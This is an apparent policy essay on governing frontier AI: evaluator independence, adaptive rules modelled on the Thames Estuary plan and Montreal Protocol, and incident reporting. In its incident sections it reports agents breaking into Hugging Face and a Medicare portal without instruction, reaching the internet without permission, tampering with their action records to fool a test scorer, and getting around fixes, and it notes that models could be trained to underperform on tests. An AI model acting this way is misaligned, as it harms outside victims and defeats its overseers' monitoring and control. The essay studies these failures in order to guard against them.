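METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, which removes the most obvious pressure on them, whereas Accenture's position is closer to that of a Gujarati auditor under the old system. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donors can support a good deal of this work. But Anthropic and OpenAI still control access to their models, and evaluators can report little without it.

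Nobody routinely repeats a random sample of the evaluators' work. This would be harder than repeating a measurement of smoke, because a judgement that a risk is low has no true value to compare it with. But a second team could check many of the facts behind the judgement. For example, it could rerun a test on a saved copy of the same model, or find out whether the monitoring covered a given training run. A government institute such as UK AISI could do this if the companies agreed or the law required it.

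Evaluators could be paid for accuracy only once such checks exist. Until then, a company or fund that rewarded them for finding faults would also encourage false alarms, and one that rewarded a smooth process would encourage them not to report problems.

A law could apply most of Gujarat's changes to AI before the science of evaluation is settled. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would use it to pay validated evaluators and assign them at random. There are few frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, so the choice would often be among only two or three candidates, but a developer could no longer refuse an evaluator who had criticised it before.

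### Are there enough competent people?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that METR's team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Unlike METR, the inspectors also answer to a public authority with legal powers.

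Outside evaluators are short of qualified staff. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators could recruit from the AI companies, as UK AISI did, and OpenAI's rules for assessors already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

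Some of the remedies above would add capacity. The federally funded research centres already employ technical staff with security clearances. Anthropic's lower tiers let specialists such as SecureBio start with one chapter of a report, and the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access later. Computer science professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the field also needs a viable business model, since someone has to pay for the work every year. A levy on developers would provide a steadier income than donations.

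A small team can also check a company's work without reading all of it, if the team chooses what to examine. Suppose a company does 50 training runs in a year and five have a serious monitoring failure. Evaluators who examine ten runs picked at random have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one run has a failure, the chance drops to 20%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single rare failure but a good way to detect careless habits, provided the evaluators draw the sample. OpenAI's agreement with METR instead names the run in advance.

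## How can rules change as fast as capabilities?

Even a well-staffed evaluator can only check a model against existing rules, which legislators may have written for much weaker models. Legal scholars call the law's tendency to fall behind technology the "pacing problem", a term that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies to AI. Flood planners and the countries that protect the ozone layer have dealt with similar problems by deciding in advance how their rules would change.

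### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Businesses depend on the technology by then, and the people who profit from it will resist changes.

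Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite his dilemma but neglect much of his other work, including several of his remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. These all make a wrong decision easier to correct. For example, a hospital that can switch between AI suppliers can drop a model that turns out to be unsafe, while one that has built its records system around a single model may have to keep using it.

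Regulators have often caught up with new technologies. Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Late regulation worked because the harm came from pollutants that scientists could identify and measure, whatever engine produced them. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible. He lists AI among the harder cases, technologies so loosely defined that a small technical change can take a product outside the rules. Researchers used such changes to get around clumsy legislative bans on cloning and stem-cell research.

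### How far behind does a rule fall?

If capabilities double every *D* months and a rule takes *L* months to write, capabilities grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the rule is finished. A doubling time of four months and a legislative process of two years give the 64-fold growth mentioned in the first section.

That figure assumes the pace holds and software tasks are a fair guide to the abilities the rule covers. Even then, a model that can work 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. A rule against fake intimate images could be as useful after two years as when drafting began, because the harm doesn't depend on how long the model can work alone.

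Two years is also optimistic. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Planners in London had a slower version of this problem. After a flood in 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and related improvements. Rising seas will eventually make the barrier inadequate, but nobody knows when. The government wastes billions of pounds if it replaces the barrier too early, but London may flood during construction if work starts too late.

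The Environment Agency responded with the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012. The plan is based on an expected sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). Ramsbottom and Reeder set out the method in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), while the agency was still preparing the plan.

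1. List what drives the risk, such as climate change or ageing flood walls.
2. For each driver, choose an indicator that someone can measure, such as the sea level at Southend.
3. Find the threshold at which the present defences stop being good enough.
4. Choose possible responses and estimate the lead time of each, meaning how long it takes to plan and build.
5. Monitor the indicator, predict when it will reach the threshold, and subtract the lead time. The result is the decision point, the latest date for deciding to act.
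6. Move the decision point earlier to allow for error in the prediction.

For example, a new or upgraded Thames Barrier has to be working by 2070. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan originally set 2050 as the deadline for choosing between the options, which left 20 years to plan and build. The first full revision, in 2023, moved this deadline to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval before construction, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2070 date stayed the same. The planners had been too optimistic about how quickly they could respond. They made a similar correction for the defences downstream of the barrier, raising the planning time from five years to between 10 and 15.

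The choice of indicator also matters. The Environment Agency wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave less time for maintenance. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports 50 closures in 2013–14 but more than ten in only two other years since the barrier opened, with no statistically significant upward trend. A rule based on a single year's closures would have set off a false alarm in 2014. The Agency instead uses the projected height of the highest regular tides, which changes more steadily, to predict when the average will reach 50.

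The Agency reviews its indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. It can move the deadlines, but in the 2021 review it did not propose to change how high the defences must eventually be. The plan also depends on others, since the Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences. In London, an act of 1879 gives it powers over owners who neglect their defences, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work.

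Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) generalized the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They distinguish a tipping point, at which an action no longer meets its objectives, from a trigger, a condition set in advance for starting the next action. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions in the style of a metro map. In one example, present policy fails after four years. Action B would last only about five more years, while actions A and D would last the century, as would C in all but one scenario. A planner could therefore begin with C if it is cheaper, provided a later switch to A or D remains possible.

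Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a model of the Rhine delta. They acknowledge that this is only a first test, because a planning method can't be proven to work in the short term. The Thames plan has so far shown that an institution can notice its own errors and change its deadlines, but the barrier decision has not yet been made.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries can also agree in advance on how to change an international rule. They did this in the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

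The *Montreal Protocol* requires its parties to assess at least every four years whether the controls are adequate, using panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The parties can then use these assessments to adjust the limits for chemicals already in the treaty. Proposals must reach the other parties six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and may decide by a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, and no party has to ratify a new treaty.

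The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the halving with a phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring it forward to 1996 for developed countries, with exceptions for essential uses. In 1995 they tightened a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the less harmful chemicals that many firms had adopted as substitutes. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the limit. The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

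That was fast for a treaty, but with the six months' notice before the meeting, such a change takes about 14 months. AI capabilities would grow about 11-fold in that time if they doubled every four months. The procedure also covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty built this way could lower a threshold for hacking ability quite quickly, but it would be slow to cover a danger that nobody had listed. AI researchers also have no measure of danger comparable to the one chemists could agree on, which was how much ozone a kilogram of each substance destroys.

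### A draft rule for AI

An adaptive rule states in advance what someone will monitor and which findings will lead to which changes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) supports building such rules around capabilities. It describes the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas's view that capabilities are a better target than particular AI techniques, because many techniques have both harmless and harmful uses, so bans on them work poorly.

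Suppose a government wants strong safeguards in place before any public model can carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert a month, or about 160 working hours. Developers would need eight months to vet customers, build monitoring and have both inspected. With a threshold *T*, a lead time *L* and a doubling time *D*, the trigger is

*T* / 2^(*L*/*D*).

If capabilities double every four months, the trigger is 160/2² = 40 hours. If they might double every three months, it falls to about 25 hours, and a cautious government would choose that. The complete rule might look like this, with hypothetical numbers throughout:

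| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of cyber task that the best model completes 80% of the time, which a state institute measures every three months |
| Trigger | The institute can no longer rule out 25 hours |
| Lead time | Eight months |
| Action | Every frontier developer starts preparing the safeguards |
| Backstop | No public release of a model that may reach 160 hours until its safeguards pass inspection |
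| If measurement fails | The trigger counts as reached |
| Review | Every six months, with published reasons for any change |

The cautious trigger may lead developers to prepare safeguards earlier than necessary. If capabilities in fact double every seven months, models will take almost 19 months to get from 25 to 160 hours, so the safeguards will be ready almost 11 months early. The backstop is for the case where the safeguards would be late. Some recent models have far exceeded the trend, so a single new model might jump from 20 hours to 160. Its developer would then have to wait until the safeguards were ready.

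The legislature has to grant the necessary powers before the trigger is reached. If it began a two-year process only then, and the safeguards could be built in the same period, the trigger would have to be 160/64 = 2.5 hours. At that level it would be hard to persuade anyone that month-long attacks were a pressing concern. Shortening the response from two years to eight months raises the trigger 16-fold, to 40 hours, so debating and passing the law in advance may help more than improving forecasts.

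The rule could not start immediately because UK AISI has few cyber tasks long enough to measure even an eight-hour ability well. It would first need to write and time much longer ones. Until then, the "if measurement fails" line would apply, and developers would have to start on the safeguards at once, which would give them a good reason to help build the tests.

### What the existing rules leave out

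Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposed a similar rule for companies. If a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain protections in place and should delay the model if they aren't ready. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arise can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that thinks it won't arise gives up little by promising. But the delay makes the promise burdensome, and Anthropic has since dropped its general pledge to pause.

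The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to including a lead time. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must define risk tiers, estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and check at least once a year whether their frameworks are still adequate. Developers set the tiers and make the forecasts themselves, so the code's effect depends heavily on whether the AI Office challenges them.

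| | What sets it off | Lead time | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A capability test | The company delays if it isn't ready | The company |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers the developer defines | The developer forecasts when it will pass the next tier | The developer changes its tiers; the EU can revise the code |
| EU compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks | The Commission, unless Parliament or member governments object |
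| EU high-risk duties | A date, for listed uses | The time between the law and the date | EU legislators |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. But the threshold becomes a worse guide to risk over time, for two reasons. First, capable models need less computing power to train. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 could be matched with about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well below the threshold. Second, cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary models above it. Raising the threshold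 would exempt some of these ordinary models but also more of the capable ones, while lowering it would cover more of both.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

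EU legislators postponed the fixed start dates for duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

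Like the Thames planners, the EU had underestimated how long preparation would take. But the planners started earlier and kept the deadline for protecting London, whereas the EU left people without the planned protection for another 12 to 16 months. There was still a good argument for postponing, because without standards companies would have had to guess what the law required, and wrong guesses would have hurt small firms most. The EU could have reduced the harm by introducing simple duties on time, such as telling applicants that a machine had screened them, and delaying only the duties that needed standards.

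### Can companies game the indicator?

An indicator becomes less useful once a company's plans depend on it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that developers will split a system into parts, rename it or move it elsewhere to stay below a threshold, while the harm continues in a less visible form. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵, or teach it to do badly on a test. Paz reasons mainly from the theory of complex systems and doesn't measure how often this happens, but Parson's examples of cloning and stem-cell research suggest the worry is realistic.

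A regulator can make evasion harder by using several indicators that are difficult to manipulate together, such as secret test tasks, use by real customers and reported incidents. Responding when any one of them crosses its trigger catches more evasion but causes more false alarms. If four independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given review, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it. The regulator could therefore investigate more closely after a single crossing and impose restrictions only if it couldn't rule out the danger.

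Tracking indicators also takes money and staff. Mengesha argues that without them, live monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Xavier would require each scheduled review to cover incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how independently a system works, so that officials can't just confirm last quarter's score.

### Can companies plan under rules that change?

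Companies plan data centres and products years ahead, so a rule that can change within months makes those investments riskier. Large developers can employ lawyers to follow every revision, but a start-up may not be able to. Adaptive rules could therefore strengthen the large developers they are supposed to control.

This is a serious drawback, but governments with no procedure for responding to new evidence still change the rules, and they improvise when they do. In June 2026, for example, the United States used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company can plan much better for a published trigger with eight months' notice than for a sudden order. The regulator could also publish its forecast of when the trigger will be reached, as the Environment Agency does with its deadlines, and exempt firms whose models are far below it.

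Companies would still not know exactly when their duties will change. They already manage similar uncertainty about energy prices and exchange rates, but a regulator should limit it by changing only the parts of a rule that depend on capabilities. The duty to report a serious incident, for example, does not need to change every six months.

### Are flexible rules easier to weaken?

A procedure that lets officials tighten a rule quickly may also let them loosen it quickly, and the companies with the most to gain from looser rules will be the best prepared to ask for them. Requiring officials to publish their reasons helps, because an official who raises a threshold then has to explain what new evidence supports it. It also helps to fix the goal and leave the timing open. The Thames planners, for example, could postpone a higher wall if the sea rose slowly, but they couldn't reduce London's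 protection to save money.

Rules can also be made harder to loosen than to tighten. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the 50% cut in CFCs would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Other adjustments to the controls also needed two-thirds of the parties voting, but those parties had to represent only half of consumption. A few large consumers could therefore block a vote to cancel the cut more easily than a vote to impose a stricter limit.

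People who think early restrictions are harmful have good reason to dislike rules that are hard to loosen. If every mistaken precaution is hard to remove, mistakes will accumulate and the law will grow steadily more restrictive. Biologists could resume most recombinant DNA research within a few years only because the NIH was willing to relax its guidelines when tests were reassuring. A better design would let a regulator tighten a rule at once but make the change expire after six months unless an independent panel confirmed it. To loosen a confirmed rule, the regulator would have to publish new test results and give outsiders time to check them, but would not need a large political majority.

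### Relying on resilience instead

All these rules depend on someone correctly guessing which ability to watch. General resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, is useful even if the guess is wrong. Hospitals with offline backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent. Stocks of protective equipment help in any epidemic, whether or not someone used a model to help start it. These measures don't slow AI development, so people who think restriction is premature can support them.

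Prevention is also never perfect. If safeguards stop each dangerous attempt 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Parson attributes the good safety record of aviation and nuclear power partly to layers of backup equipment and training, which reduce the danger even when engineers don't fully understand how a failure might start. But these layers exist in a fairly small number of facilities run by competent organisations, while millions of people will use AI systems in places with very different defences.

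Resilience needs lead time as well. A hospital group that takes three years to replace its old software can't wait to see which attacks become common before it starts. Resilience also tends to get too little money, because everyone benefits from a well-defended power grid but its operator pays for the defences. And it can't help with harms that leave nothing to recover. Mengesha, who argues for much more investment in resilience, still thinks prevention matters most for existential risks, so a government that relied on backups and stockpiles alone would be assuming that those risks are negligible.

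## What can an institution do when an incident comes before the rules are ready?

Writing and passing an adaptive rule can take years, and a serious incident may happen first. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had not told them to do either. The two cases show where institutions lose time between an agent's first unauthorised step and an effective response.

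### Two break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then, the company had shut the intruder out and reported the attack to the police. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but did not know whose they were.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the intruder was its own AI and said so publicly on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs.

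The Medicare breach had happened earlier, on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). An agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, and apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

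| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice to the victim | About 1 day | At least 29 days |
| Notice to the victim's first protective step | None, the victim had already acted | 5 days |
| Break-in to first public disclosure | 5 days, by the victim | More than three months |

### What caused the delays?

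OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning did not cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

OpenAI staff had also seen warning signs. In late May one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and posting on an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the May discovery was. Their teams fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. Part of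 OpenAI's problem was therefore communication between its own teams.

The Medicare breach came 23 days before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI found it only because the attack prompted a review of old test and training runs. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, it might have isolated its agents better before they reached Hugging Face.

The delay in telling Australia had a different cause. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical contacts.

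OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident's impact as low. This was reasonable by the usual measure, since the agent had apparently taken no personal data, but that measure did not account for what was new about the case. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

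OpenAI has since promised to notify victims even when it has only partial information. When another of its agents got into a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. A company can evidently notify victims faster without a new law, although OpenAI was about to face a parliamentary inquiry.

### What counts as an incident?

A reliable system for handling incidents needs a definition of an incident, a duty to report, a deadline, a recipient who can act on reports, an investigator, and a way to turn the findings into new rules. American officials were still at an early stage in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sketched the problem at a government workshop two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

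On 16 October, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review gives the agencies' two definitions.

- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit their task or keep humans in charge.
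- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, whether or not it attacks anything, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The agencies treat it as a different problem when a criminal tricks an agent with hidden text, because the agent's actions then count as instructed.

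Both break-ins fit the first definition. MeriTalk reported a less dramatic case that probably fits too. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The agents may not have hacked anything, but the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. If an agent found a working password for a hospital's server, considered using it and stopped, that would be closer to a near miss. Companies still have to decide which actions are "significant".

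California's SB 53 covers much less. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

1. theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

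The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside all four. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth, because the agents tampered with records of their own actions. But they did so mainly to fool the test's scoring system, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. Under the narrow definition, companies don't have to report trivial faults, but it also leaves out incidents that could have warned others before anyone was hurt.

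### Who must report, and how soon?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it closer to California's law, has a shorter deadline. The British and Australian governments have announced plans but not settled the details.

| | What to report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Affected parties; CAISI and the NSA | Voluntary |
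| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State emergency office; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator | Applies from January 2027 |
| UK proposals | Serious incidents and near misses | Undecided | Undecided | Under consideration |
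| Australian plan | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Undecided | Undecided | Bill due in 2027 |

The agency learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after the break-in. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have reduced this to 69 days and a 72-hour deadline to 57. Neither deadline would have shortened the time before discovery, which made up most of the delay. Neal Swaelens, head of the security firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless companies also monitor what their agents are doing.

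If a deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can benefit from not looking for one. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to monitor agents and keep the logs, with penalties if they don't.

The British government wants to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objects that the government's October announcement contains "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She adds in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that even the reporting duty might apply only to incident victims that operate essential services.

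The Medicare case supports her criticism. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it, so a duty on the victim alone might have produced no report. But in the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, and the developer didn't know its agents were involved. A government therefore needs reports from both developers and victims. Developers should also have to tell the victim directly, as the American practices recommend. Under California's law, the report goes to the state, and that would have been of little immediate use to an agency in Australia.

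Critics of mandatory reporting can point out that deadlines often fail to produce prompt reports. An Australian audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia had sent 117 of 165 data breach notices to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of the breach. Broad definitions of an incident could also overwhelm officials with minor reports, and detailed reports could help attackers if leaked.

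A short first notice would reduce some of these problems. It would state what happened, who may be affected and what the developer has stopped, with an explanation to follow. European data protection law already allows reporting in stages for personal data breaches. The first explanation may be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test answers. METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The July notice was still useful because defenders could start protecting themselves without knowing the reason for the attack.

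### A recipient able to act

An incident report has little value if the office that receives it can't act on it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that reporting laws are written as if the recipient can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage, but don't provide for a recipient that can. One such recipient, California's emergency office, mostly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

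The office that receives an incident report will also have less money than the company that files it. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of possible incidents, according to Information Age. At that rate, a month of review costs at least $15 million, about as much as Transformer's estimate of CAISI's funding for all of 2026. No public office could afford to repeat such a review, so the office has to rely on evidence that the developer preserves.

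The October practices recommend keeping the model's weights and earlier versions, the test environment, and unalterable, time-stamped records of the model's actions and reasoning. They also recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family check them. Investigators also need tools that work in an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the data contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it recommends having one ready before an incident.

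Before restarting the agents, a company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what happened. In early July OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood what the agents' behaviour meant, and the agents soon got around the repairs.

### Who investigates?

In the outside investigation at OpenAI, the three researchers spent six days on site and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The researchers' report can therefore explain much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI failed to act on what its staff had seen in May.

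METR wants future investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, which training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. An investigator would need those instructions to apply the October definition, which depends on whether the agents did something no one had instructed them to do.

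American transport has a better arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the regulator. The board can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone. It publishes recommendations, and the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. The department can refuse a recommendation but must give its reasons. A body with similar powers to investigate AI incidents would provide the missing way to turn their lessons into rules, and it could examine the government's response as well as the company's.

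On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. It plans compulsory reporting and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The legislation is not due until 2027. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is also considering compulsory reporting.

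### Learning from near misses

People who want AI developers to report near misses often point to aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

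The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976 and has successfully run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since.

- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
- The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and neither does someone with another violation in the previous five years.
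- Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports and warn the people who can fix the problem.

The system is good at revealing hazards nobody had noticed, which AI developers also need. It can't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary.

Reports would be harder to keep confidential in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but a description of an unusual training run could identify the company and perhaps the team. Employees may also fear their employer more than the government, so the recipient would have to keep names from both. CAISI could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation, because it can't punish developers. But it would have to be free to publish warnings, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its evaluations. The NSA, the other recipient named in the October practices, might deter employees of companies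 in dispute with the Defense Department.

Protection for those who report incidents honestly should also have limits. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties under the Australian plan. That makes sense for an unexpected failure, but less sense for a company that keeps reporting the same failure or for a real break-in whose victims need to know. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes continuous sharing of lessons from formal notice to an authority.

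### Preparing for a crisis nobody can predict

Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic led Britain's risk register for years, but the resulting plans did not allow for a disease that people spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. AI crises are even harder to rank. Capability-based planning, which American defence and emergency planners already use, starts instead with functions that would help in many different crises. (A capability here is something a government can do, not something a model can do.)

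Mengesha and colleagues apply the method in three stages. They first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar stories, they choose three yes-or-no questions for each class and look for scenarios that match each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated and whether the AI acted without human approval. A planner who considered only criminal hackers would have missed the Medicare breach, in which nobody intended the harm, one company controlled the model and the agent acted without human approval.

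Next they list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For every scenario, they judge whether each capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do, on separate three-point scales.

Finally, they rank the capabilities under several decision rules. Suppose planners consider ten scenarios. Coordination between agencies helps somewhat in nine of them but never ends the crisis, while cutting off a model's computers ends it in three and is useless in the rest. If the rule counts every scenario in which a capability helps without causing severe harm, coordination scores 90% and the cut-off 30%. If it counts only scenarios in which the capability ends the crisis, coordination scores 0% and the cut-off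 still scores 30%.

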